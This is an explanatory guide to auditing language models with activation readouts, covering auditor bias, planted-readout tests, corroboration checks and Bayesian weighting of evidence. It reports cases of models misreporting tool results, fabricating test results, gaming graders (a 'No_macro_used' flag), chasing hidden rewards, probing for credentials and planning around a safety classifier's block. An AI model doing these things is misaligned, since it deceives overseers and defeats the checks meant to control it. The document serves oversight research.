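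Experiencing failures can help more than hearing about them, but the benefit seems limited to the kind of failure experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced missed alarms, while others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms reduced errors of omission but did not make participants less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. In another experiment from the same group, practice with wrong diagnoses led operators to check more of the data behind each diagnosis.

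A later paper, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), found that an aid's failures affect users more than its successes do. Failures are therefore effective in training, but a session full of them could teach auditors to dismiss correct readouts. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In the experiments, the best-trained students still followed more than 40% of the false instructions, which is consistent with that conclusion.

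A training set for auditors should contain readouts with the wrong theme, readouts that never mention a secret known to be in the model, and enough correct ones that auditors don't learn to distrust every readout. Examples with invented surnames would mostly teach auditors to catch invented surnames. Models with planted secrets can provide ground truth for some claims about hidden content, but not for whether a model knew it was fabricating, so training can't directly cover the most important error. Assembling the set could take a day or more, and it would need revising for each new NLA because error rates differ between training runs.

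### Accountability for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the false engine-fire experiment, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Professional pilots also already answer for their decisions every day, so being held accountable by an experimenter may add little.

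Company auditors may feel accountable for finishing before the launch date rather than for being accurate. Making them accountable for accuracy requires a record of when they were right. The record should count both wrongly dismissed findings and false accusations, because auditors judged only on missed dangers can protect themselves by flagging everything. Keeping the record takes little time, but it can't include an auditor's accuracy on claims about cognition.

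### Planting readouts from other transcripts

Airports face a similar difficulty, because real bombs are so rare that you can learn almost nothing from a security officer's record about whether they would notice one. Airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts X-ray pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags. The software typically alters 1% to 4% of bag images and, as soon as the officer responds, tells them whether the threat was artificial. The insertions also keep officers alert, since people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see.

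In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 officers over four years. Officers who detected more of them were more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. For each increase of one standard deviation in the detection rate for artificial items, the odds of catching a real one were about 1.5 times as high. But officers detected a higher share of the artificial items than of the real ones, perhaps because some of the artificial images look unrealistic.

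In an auditor's version, a coordinator would replace some genuine readouts with readouts from unrelated transcripts and keep a private record of the swaps. For each passage, readers would record whether the readout made them more confident that the model knew its results were false. A swapped-in readout carries no information about the activation it supposedly describes, so it should increase readers' confidence much less often than a genuine one. If 60% of genuine readouts and 55% of swapped-in ones make readers more confident, auditors can learn almost nothing from a reader's increased confidence.

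This test is unusually useful for claims about cognition because it doesn't require anyone to know what the model believed. But a borrowed readout could happen to be true of the new passage, so the count measures how well readers tell borrowed readouts from genuine ones rather than how often they believe falsehoods. The count also depends on the verbalizer. If a verbalizer writes "inventing a narrative" about every made-up result, even the best reader can't tell which readout is borrowed when both passages contain made-up results.

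The borrowed readouts have to be plausible, because anyone would spot one about Korean history in a coding session, and a perfect score would then prove nothing. The coordinator should borrow from similar conversations, remove names that give the swap away, and replace all the readouts for a passage so that none stands out. Mixing in readouts from models with known secrets, along with their own transcripts, would test for the opposite error of dismissing a correct finding.

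Individual scores need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences in skill. They needed about 100 insertions per officer to reach 0.7, and about twice as many to reach 0.8. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If readouts behaved like the airport images, a score based on six borrowed readouts would have a reliability of about 0.12. A day's score would therefore be useless for ranking auditors. Results pooled across a team become informative sooner. If a team accepts 4 of 12 borrowed readouts, the 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate is 10% to 65%. If it accepts 40 of 120, the interval is about 25% to 42%, or somewhat wider if readers differ a lot.

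Planting fake readouts takes up auditors' reading time. It may also make them more suspicious of everything, which is why the comparison with genuine readouts matters. Planted readouts can also contaminate the audit, so auditors should judge each affected passage again with its real readout before anyone files a finding, just as airport officers inspect a bag again without the artificial item.

### Separating exploration from judgement

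A reasonable objection to reading transcripts first is that it wastes the tool, since nobody can read every transcript to find the few that matter. The readouts can also suggest an explanation, as they did in the hidden-motive exercise, and an auditor who has to reach a view before opening them may never think of it.

The objection is right about exploration, where a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it, but in judgement a false lead can end up as a finding. The two jobs can go to different people and use different transcripts. An explorer reads readouts in any order and produces a question such as "What information did the model have about whether its tests had run?" Readers then answer it on transcripts the explorer has not used, reading them first without readouts. The readout phrase that prompted the question doesn't count as evidence for the answer.

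The question will still hint to readers at what the tool flagged. Neutral wording helps, as does including transcripts in which the model did run its tests, because readers who received only suspicious cases would soon learn to expect a problem.

A team of four could do this in a day with 24 short transcripts. The times below are estimates, allowing about ten minutes to read each transcript.

| Time | Work |
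|---|---|
| 9:00–10:30 | The explorer reads readouts from one batch of transcripts and writes a question. Two readers practise on examples with known answers. The coordinator then picks 24 other transcripts that bear on the question. |
| 10:30–12:30 | Each reader reads 12 transcripts without readouts, and records a probability and the supporting passages for each. Meanwhile, the coordinator swaps some readouts. |
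| 13:30–14:45 | Each reader opens readouts for three passages per transcript. Six of the 36 sets are borrowed. The reader gives a reason for changing or keeping each estimate. |
| 14:45–15:15 | The coordinator reveals the swaps, and readers judge those passages again with the genuine readouts. |
| 15:15–16:15 | Each reader takes up to four of the other's most consequential transcripts and repeats both steps without seeing the first record. |
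| 16:15–17:00 | The readers compare records and write up their findings, including any disagreement they could not resolve. |

This process takes four working days for 24 short conversations, and a team could cover far fewer long coding sessions in that time. A team with less time could plant readouts on only some days and reuse its training examples until the NLA changes. It should keep the transcript-first estimate and the separate second reading for any finding that could delay or permit a release, because nobody can form an unbiased first impression after opening the readout.

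## Corroborating a readout by independent means

Two careful readers can agree about a readout and both be wrong, because they are relying on text from the same verbalizer. So a finding that could affect a release needs support from a different kind of evidence.

Two methods corroborate each other only to the extent that their errors have different causes, so whether they count as independent depends on which error the auditor is worried about. The auditor can write down the most likely way for the readout to be false, then work out what the second method would show in that case. Suppose the auditor worries that the verbalizer, rather than the target model, inferred that the results were invented. A second sample from the same verbalizer would probably contain the same inference, so it would not help detect this error. It would still help detect a stray phrase that the verbalizer writes only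 once in twenty attempts.

### The frozen sensors of Lufthansa flight 1829

An aircraft stalls if its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The Airbus A321 has three sensors that measure this angle, and its flight computers reject any sensor that disagrees too much with the others. On 5 November 2014, on a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board, the computers rejected the only working sensor, according to the interim report by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015).

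About eight minutes after take-off, at an outside temperature of −35°C, two of the sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. The stall protection takes over at a lower angle as an aircraft speeds up, and that angle had dropped to 4.2 degrees when the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The computers then pushed the nose down, and within a minute the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected the third sensor. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* explains that they were programmed to treat two similar values as correct.

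The computers compared each value with the mean of all three. If two sensors show *a* and the third shows *b*, their distances from the mean are

$$\left|a - \frac{2a+b}{3}\right| = \frac{|a-b|}{3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|b - \frac{2a+b}{3}\right| = \frac{2\,|a-b|}{3}$$

When two of three sensors agree, the third is twice as far from the mean as the other two, so it reaches the rejection threshold first, even if it is the only accurate one.

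The false agreement also misled the people trying to fix the problem. A fault message named the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested checking the values and, if necessary, switching off the unit that processed that sensor's data. The crew switched it off, but nothing changed. After reviewing the values, the technicians suspected that the other two sensors had frozen. When the crew switched off one of those units, the protection stopped and the pilots no longer had to pull back constantly to stay level.

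All three sensors had the same part number. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), an order from the European aviation safety regulator, notes that such sensors seemed more susceptible to adverse conditions than a newer type from another manufacturer. Airlines had to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with the newer type but could keep an old one as the standby. The two main sensors are therefore still identical and could fail together, though this should happen less often.

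Using sensors from different manufacturers doesn't remove every shared cause of failure. In 2008, an airliner on which two sensors had frozen crashed near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. Flight Safety Foundation reports that water had entered both sensors during the same rinsing three days earlier.

### Shared causes of error in an audit

An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so the two may share mistaken associations. If the target model links missing tools with dishonesty, the copy probably does too. If an auditor then asks the target model whether it was lying, the answer comes from nearly the same weights as the readout.

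The reconstructor isn't independent either, because it learned from the verbalizer's text. In the small models where Dingeto found private codes, reconstruction depended on the coded claims in 53% to 89% of cases with the usual reconstructor. With a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the figure was only 8% to 23%.

Judges often come from the same model family as well. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, one Claude model wrote the warm-start summaries, a second became the verbalizer, and a third, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the verbalizer's claims were true. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test for favouritism in which Claude models scored transcripts for safe behaviour after being falsely told that either Claude or another company's model had written them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when they thought Claude was the writer.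 For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Scoring transcripts is a different task from checking readouts, so the test doesn't show that Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the readouts were biased, but an auditor can easily guard against the possibility by using a judge from another developer.

Even methods with nothing else in common may read the same activation. Denamganaï gives a formal account of why this matters. Let *π* be one run of the target model, *T*(*π*) the set of claims that are true of that run, and *X*(*π*) the part of it that a method reads. If the method reads *x*, the claims that it can settle are those that hold in every run that would have produced the same *x*:

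$$A_X(x) = \bigcap\,\{\,T(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\,\}$$

Tools that work only from an activation can't settle a question that the activation leaves open, however many are used. Suppose a model planning to deceive and a model that has just noticed its own mistake can produce the same activation. Readouts, probes and sparse autoencoders applied to this activation could make one explanation more likely, but they couldn't establish which was true. That would take evidence from elsewhere, such as earlier tokens, other layers or an experiment.

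### Ranking the checks

Auditors should first reread the source for every readout because this takes little effort, although it settles only the claims that can be checked against the source. The table lists the other checks from least to most independent of the verbalizer's errors.

| Check | What it shares with the readout | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples or neighbouring tokens | Verbalizer and similar activations | The phrase is not a one-off | The verbalizer is not consistently wrong |
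| Another interpretability method | Activation | The activation encodes the general subject | The model used that information |
| Intervention with an edited readout | Reconstructor | Changing a representation can change behaviour | The representation had that effect in the original case |
| Changed prompts | Nothing, if auditors measure behaviour instead of readouts | Which parts of the input matter | What the model believed |
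| Search of the training data | Only the hypothesis | A likely origin of the behaviour | What the model represented in one conversation |
| Outside replication | Little, if outsiders use their own tools | The result does not depend on one team's choices | A cause that the original experiment did not test |

A more independent check isn't always better, because it may test a different claim. A training-data search is more independent of the verbalizer than an intervention is, but it can't show whether a belief affected an answer.

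Repeated claims deserve some weight because claims about the text are more often true when they recur, though nobody has shown this for claims about cognition. Agreement with a sparse autoencoder supports a readout's theme better than its details, because the autoencoder's features tend to represent broad concepts. For example, a feature for Korean history would be consistent with a readout that named the wrong Korean king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the two methods even though many of the readouts' specific claims were false.

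Weak agreement is harder to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, compares readouts with a linear probe for awareness of being tested. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the readouts, but Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that both methods clearly flagged. Even if two methods have unrelated errors, they provide little corroboration if neither is accurate. If such methods correlate with the truth at *a* and *b*, they correlate with each other at *ab*, so a correlation of 0.2 between them would mean that at least one correlates with the truth at 0.45 or less.

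Two unrelated methods will sometimes agree by chance. If a verbalizer flags 7% of 10,000 turns and an unrelated probe flags 5%, about 35 turns will get both flags. An auditor should therefore check whether the methods agree more often than expected by chance before treating a few striking examples as corroboration.

Two results can also be too easy to reconcile. In one session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Sparse autoencoder features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation activated, while the readouts described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic judged these results compatible, reasoning that the features showed that the model was getting around a check but not that it thought this was wrong. That may be correct, but the same features would also have seemed to support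 a readout in which the model felt guilty, so they do little to corroborate either version. Before looking at the features, auditors should decide which ones would contradict the readout.

Dingeto made probes a stronger check by training the target model so that chosen facts stay easy for a probe to read. In a small language model trained this way, a separately fitted probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. When he rewrote readouts to include lies that the reconstruction score would miss, the probe still separated truth from lies 95% of the time, while the ordinary probe was at chance. The method requires labelled examples of each chosen fact, but nobody has such labels for whether a model knows it is fabricating. Dingeto also found that probes fell to near chance after the model was trained for 1,500 more steps, so auditors need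 to refit or realign a probe for each new version.

Outside researchers have so far tested the method on open models. The secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues supports Anthropic's view that readouts can contain information missing from the text. Anthropic's researchers also found that the rate of confabulation stayed flat during training, but Lek and colleagues did not reproduce this. Neither result confirms or refutes a finding about a particular Claude conversation, because outsiders can't check such a finding without access to Claude's activations.

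### The misreported tool result

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its auditors noticed that the model sometimes misreported tool results. In one test, they gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the system card, the first internal features the auditors examined concerned bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model was deliberately misleading the user.

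The readouts suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer rather than the tool's. References to deception appeared in them only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

The auditors then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. Another, for "ends in 92", was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the answer, but the first contributed more.

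The graph is good corroboration because it doesn't use the verbalizer. It can also provide evidence about causes because it traces the computation from question to answer, whereas a readout describes one activation. But the graph depends on researchers' feature labels and on an approximate calculation of the features' effects. Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether the model then reported 492 would be a more direct test.

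The graph supports the claim that the model reused its earlier answer, but it doesn't show that the model was unaware of the mismatch. Features for deception became active after it wrote 491, and a readout from the next token described a "manipulative response". When the auditors had the model write the user's next message, it wrote messages such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The auditors concluded that the model had recognised the discrepancy after giving its answer. The invented user messages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model had access to the whole conversation while writing them and might have noticed the discrepancy only then.

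Timing also matters for the Mythos 5.1 readout. The phrase "inventing a narrative" would be better evidence of a plan if it appeared before the model began to write the false result, although it could still be the verbalizer's own inference. If it appears only after that point, it may reflect what the model has just written.

### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in other languages. In one case, a distressed user wrote that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. Russia appeared in the readouts at the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka, and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the same word. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that the model replied in Russian because it associated vodka with Russia.

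Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian, so the word "vodka" wasn't necessary for the switch to Russian. They didn't use the verbalizer to measure this result, so the verbalizer's errors couldn't affect it, but the experiment didn't show what had caused the switch.

The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. A model trained on such examples could learn to search English messages for hints of the writer's "real" language. The researchers later found examples of this kind in the training data.

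That discovery is the strongest corroboration in Anthropic's cases because the malformed training examples exist independently of the verbalizer, which can invent a story about a Russian user. The hypothesis also led to a specific prediction that could easily have been wrong. A very large dataset may contain a few examples of almost any mistake, so the number of malformed examples matters. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without them, but the search established the cause well enough for an audit. It didn't show whether the model believed this particular user was Russian, but the developer didn't need to know that to fix the data.

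Searching training data can be simple. Anthropic searched for key phrases and commands and traced some of Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions to training examples that had reinforced them. Outside auditors can do the same only if the developer gives them access to the data or runs the search for them.

In the Russian case, an auditor could also easily count one method twice. The system card attributes the early mentions of Russian to an activation oracle, while the later paper attributes them to an NLA. But the card's "oracle" produced free-form descriptions instead of answering questions, and both documents report the same analysis of five transcripts. The two probably describe the same tool, or two versions of it, so an auditor should count them as one source.

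### Changing a reward into a penalty

In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. The readouts indicated that the model knew even numbers earned a reward and suspected an alignment test.

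The researchers tested the part about the reward by editing the readout. They changed "reward" to "penalty", passed the original text *z* and the edited text *z*′ through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation *h*:

$$\Delta = \hat{h}(z') - \hat{h}(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. They averaged the vector over five readouts, added it at a single token of the instructions, and repeated the procedure ten times with new readouts. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and all its answers were still numbers.

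The random vector is an important control because any disturbance might change the model's answers. The edit also named no particular number for the model to repeat. The vector came from the NLA's own reconstructor, so the test isn't fully independent, but a private code between verbalizer and reconstructor would be unlikely to change the target model's answers in the predicted direction. The model also gave even numbers more often when the researchers increased the reward in the prompt, which supports the same conclusion without using the NLA.

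These results support the claim that information about the reward influenced the answer. They don't support the readout's other claim, that the model suspected an alignment test, because the researchers didn't edit that part. Each claim in a readout needs its own evidence.

The result is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt or the numerical details of the computation could switch the model between odd and even numbers. The experiment appears impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

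The result can't corroborate similar readouts from other models, either. During training, Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Readouts described this as a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic says it didn't test whether the model's awareness of a grader affected what it wrote in that case.

Interventions can also have unexpected effects. When Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for credentials it lacked, Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The search became less common because the model refused to continue. Weakening the feature had the same effect, but because the model no longer considered the search. An auditor who tried only one direction would have misunderstood what the feature did. Testing both directions at several strengths is safer.

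### The poem that only half changed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same editing method on a poem, with less success. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The readout at the end of the line suggested the model planned to finish the rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the readout and added the resulting vector at the line break.

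With a strong enough vector, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common replacements. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were strange, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer in which earlier research had located the planning.

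The readout could be right despite the failures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread across several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have rebuilt it badly. The edited text contained both "mouse" and "house", so the successes might only show that the vector makes those words more likely anywhere. Adding the same vector to a passage that doesn't rhyme would help to test this. If mice appeared there too, the successes would be weak evidence of planning.

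An auditor should report a result like this with its success rate and controls. Writing only that "a causal test confirmed the plan" would omit that the intervention failed about half the time.

### A minimum rule for each kind of claim

Auditors can't run every check on every readout, but they can set a minimum for claims that enter an audit report. At least one piece of support should come from a method that doesn't use the verbalizer or its reconstructor, and the auditor should name the error that this method guards against. Repeated readouts count as one source. The table gives a reasonable minimum for each kind of claim.

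| Claim | Minimum support |
|---|---|
| The text contains a name, quotation or event | The relevant passage in the source |
| The model has something in mind that the text never mentions | The content is absent from readouts of comparable innocent cases, and a method without the verbalizer also finds it |
| The model held a belief in this conversation | Readouts and behaviour both change as predicted when auditors change what the model has reason to believe, and a method without the verbalizer agrees |
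| A particular cue or belief caused the behaviour | Changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour, and a control change does not |
| The model intended to deceive | Evidence that it held the relevant belief before the false statement, and that the belief affected the statement |
| The behaviour came from certain training data | The data contain examples that match a prediction made before the search |
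| The model is not hiding something | The tool finds planted examples of the same thing in a closely related model, and behavioural tests find nothing |

The explanation for the Russian replies meets this standard. So does the claim that the reward influenced the choice of number, at least in that artificial setting. The account of the tool result falls slightly short because an attribution graph estimates a cause without changing it. The rabbit rhyme lacks a good enough control. Even evidence that met the minimum standard for a belief wouldn't prove that the model held it, because some other encoded feature could have changed in the same way.

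The Mythos 5.1 readout meets the standard only for the claim that no simulation took place. To test whether the model knew this, auditors could rerun the conversation with a convincing fake tool result showing that the second strategy had won, which would give the model good reason to believe that the tests had run. If the readouts still contained "inventing a narrative", the phrase would be poor evidence of what the model knew. If the phrase disappeared, auditors could look for the same change with a probe and in the model's answers to questions about its tests. To claim intent, auditors would also need an intervention showing that the knowledge affected what the model wrote. If there isn't time for these tests before the release decision, auditors should report that the model made up its results and that nobody has established whether it knew.

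## Calculating how far a readout should change a judgement

A readout that can't establish what a model knew may still make one answer more likely than another. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, which depends on how often the tool raises false alarms and how common the problem is.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let *D* be the claim that a model knowingly deceives in a certain kind of task, and *E* the finding that a readout from such a task describes knowing deception. The odds of *D* are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule is then

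$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The first term on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds of the problem before anyone considers the readout. They come from the base rate, which is how common the problem is. The second term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the finding appears when the problem is present as when it is absent. Their product is the posterior odds. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

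Suppose, using invented numbers, that a readout of knowing deception appears in 30% of transcripts from models known to deceive and 5% of transcripts from honest controls. The likelihood ratio is 6. If 2% of comparable models deceive, the prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 6 gives posterior odds of 0.122, or a 10.9% probability that the model deceives.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models with one transcript each, 20 deceive. The tool flags 6 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 honest models, so only 6 of the 55 flagged models are deceptive.

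A 5% false alarm rate means that an honest model has a 5% chance of being flagged. An auditor who concludes from this that a flagged model is 95% likely to be deceptive has confused that chance with the chance that a flagged model is honest. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), suggests a standard paragraph warning readers against it.

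### What silence is worth

With a tool like this, a readout that contains nothing about deception is much weaker evidence of honesty than a flag is of deception. Such readouts occur for 70% of the deceptive transcripts and 95% of the honest ones, so their likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. One of them lowers the probability of deception only from 2% to 1.5%, whereas a flag raised it more than fivefold.

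Reducing false alarms would not change this. Even with none, silence would still have a ratio of 0.70, because the tool misses 70% of deceptive transcripts. A tool with a 5% false-alarm rate would have to catch 95% of deceptive transcripts for its silence to count as strongly for honesty as a flag counts against it.

Silence across many transcripts is weaker evidence when the misses share a cause, as they often do. Ten independent silences would have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.047, which would lower a 2% probability to 0.1%. But in the hidden-motive exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned the idea behind the model's odd habits, so reading more transcripts at that layer would probably not have helped.

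Suppose that the tool is blind to deception in half of all deceptive models, which it flags at the honest rate of 5%, and flags 55% of transcripts from the other half. Its average is still 30%, and one silence still has a ratio of 0.74. But *n* silent transcripts from the same model have a ratio of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.45}{0.95}\right)^{n}$$

This never falls below one half, so no number of silent transcripts can bring 2% below about 1%.

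When a more sensitive tool raises no flag, that result can be reassuring. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on two specially trained models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, so the likelihood ratio is about 31 for a flag and about 0.06 for no flag. With this probe, the absence of a flag would lower a 2% probability to 0.1%. These rates come from one pair of models, though, and may not hold for a different model with a different secret.

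### Independent findings and repeated ones

Suppose a second method also points to deception, with a likelihood ratio of 8. If the two findings are independent, the odds rise from 0.122 to 0.98, and the probability from 10.9% to 49.5%.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), which derives the same rule for a forecasting system, states the condition for multiplying ratios: the findings must be independent given the outcome. They can agree often overall, since both respond to deception. But among honest models, a false alarm from one method must not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same goes for hits among deceptive models. When this fails, the second ratio has to take the first finding into account:

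$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid D, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } D, E_1)}$$

If the second finding repeats the first, it appears whenever the first does, so both probabilities are 1 and the probability of deception stays at 10.9%. Most real cases fall in between. If, among the transcripts the first method flagged, the second finding appears in 60% of the deceptive ones and 30% of the honest ones, the ratio is 2 and the probability of deception rises to 19.7%.

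*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a way to price the mistake. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If the correct probability is *b* and someone reports *q*, the expected score is

$$b(1-b) + (q-b)^2$$

and lower is better. An auditor who counts a repeated finding as independent reports 49.5% instead of 10.9%. The unavoidable part of the score is 0.097, and the double counting adds 0.149.

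The transcript is also evidence, and an auditor can easily count it twice, as the radiologists did when they treated an AI's prediction as independent of the image that both they and the AI had read. In the Mythos 5.1 conversation, the transcript already showed that the model had made up its test results. Suppose that half of all models that do this do it knowingly. The auditor should then compare how often the readout appears in the knowing and unknowing cases. If "inventing a narrative" appears in 30% of the knowing cases and 25% of the unknowing ones, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises from 50% to 55%. Applying the ratio of 6 would raise it to 86%, but that ratio came from a comparison with ordinary honest transcripts, most of which contain no made-up results.

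ENFSI's *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European network of forensic institutes, warns that comparing the prosecution's account with the claim that the suspect "has nothing to do with it" may maximise the likelihood ratio. For the same reason, an auditor should compare deception with the most plausible innocent explanation.

### When the inputs are uncertain

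The table shows the probability of deception after one incriminating readout, keeping the tool's hit rate at 30%.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 38.0% | 10.9% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 76.9% | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The same readout can leave deception very unlikely or make it the best explanation. Auditors can measure the false-alarm rate, so that is where effort pays off first. If *a* of *m* deceptive transcripts and *b* of *n* honest ones produce a flag, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from LR/*k* to LR × *k*, where

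$$k = \exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{n}}\right)$$

With 30 flags in 100 deceptive transcripts and 5 in 100 honest ones, the interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 2.4 to 14.8, and the probability of deception from 4.7% to 23%. Most of the width comes from having only five false alarms. If the rates stay the same, testing 1,000 honest transcripts narrows the interval to between 4.0 and 9.0, while testing 1,000 deceptive ones only narrows it to between 2.5 and 14.2. Honest transcripts are also much easier to obtain.

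Someone who needs a single ratio should average the possible false-alarm rates, not the ratios. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is 5%, which gives a ratio of 6. Averaging the two possible ratios, 30 and 3.3, gives nearly 17, which greatly overstates the evidence.

### A readout picked from hundreds

So far the auditor has looked at one transcript. Suppose instead that the auditor runs the tool on 300 transcripts from one model and reports the most incriminating. An honest model would produce about 15 flagged transcripts, so finding one says almost nothing. Like false alarms over many tokens, the problem grows with the size of the search. If the transcripts are independent, the ratio for finding at least one flag among *n* of them is

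$$\frac{1 - 0.70^{\,n}}{1 - 0.95^{\,n}}$$

The likelihood ratio for finding at least one flag falls from 6 for one transcript to 3.7 for five, 1.6 for 20 and almost exactly 1 for 300. Finding a flag somewhere in 300 transcripts therefore leaves a 2% base rate of deception at 2%. The total number of flags is far more informative, because a deceptive model would produce about 90 and a non-deceptive one about 15. An auditor who reports one striking example without the total leaves out the useful part of the evidence.

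Searches can also be hard to notice. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) point out in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* that matching a cut wire to a tool involves many comparisons, each of which could produce a false match, even though the examiner reaches one conclusion. Auditors do something similar when they decide that a phrase is incriminating only after reading it. "Inventing a narrative of having run the experiment" may never appear in the honest controls, but many other phrases would have impressed the auditor just as much, so the false-alarm rate has to count how often any of them appears there.

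ENFSI asks examiners to write down the possible findings, and how probable each would be under both accounts, before they examine anything. If an examiner already knows the results, ENFSI suggests that a colleague who hasn't seen them do this instead. Auditors could do the same before they open the readouts.

*A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* reports that, after two decades of debate about suspects whom police find by searching a DNA database, the prevailing view is that the search tends to strengthen the case against the person who matches. It can do so because somebody left the DNA, and the search has ruled out everyone in the database who doesn't match. An audit usually lacks both conditions, since there may be no deception to find, and when a weak tool finds none, that rules out very little.

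Searching many transcripts does no harm if the auditor's question concerns only the flagged transcript. If 2% of all transcripts contain knowing deception and the hit and false-alarm rates are the same, a flagged transcript has a 10.9% chance of containing it, however many others the auditor searched. The auditor would be wrong, though, to treat that transcript as fresh evidence about the whole model.

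### Why a share of true claims is not a likelihood ratio

Auditors already have some published figures, and it is tempting to put them into the formula. The text supported 24% of the claims about details in readouts from Claude Opus 4.6. That figure is how often a claim is true, given that the tool made it. A likelihood ratio compares how often the tool makes a claim when it is true with how often it makes the claim when it is false. Converting one into the other requires the prior odds:

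$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{0.24/0.76}{\text{prior odds}}$$

The text supports details of this kind 24% of the time. If such a detail would be right for one text in 1,000 by chance, the ratio is about 315. If it would be right for 24% of texts anyway, the ratio is 1. A theme that fits half of all texts has a ratio of only 1.8 when the text supports it 64% of the time. A type of claim that is usually false can therefore be stronger evidence than one that is usually true. The 24% applies only to claims about the text, so it can't be used to calculate a ratio for claims about what a model knew.

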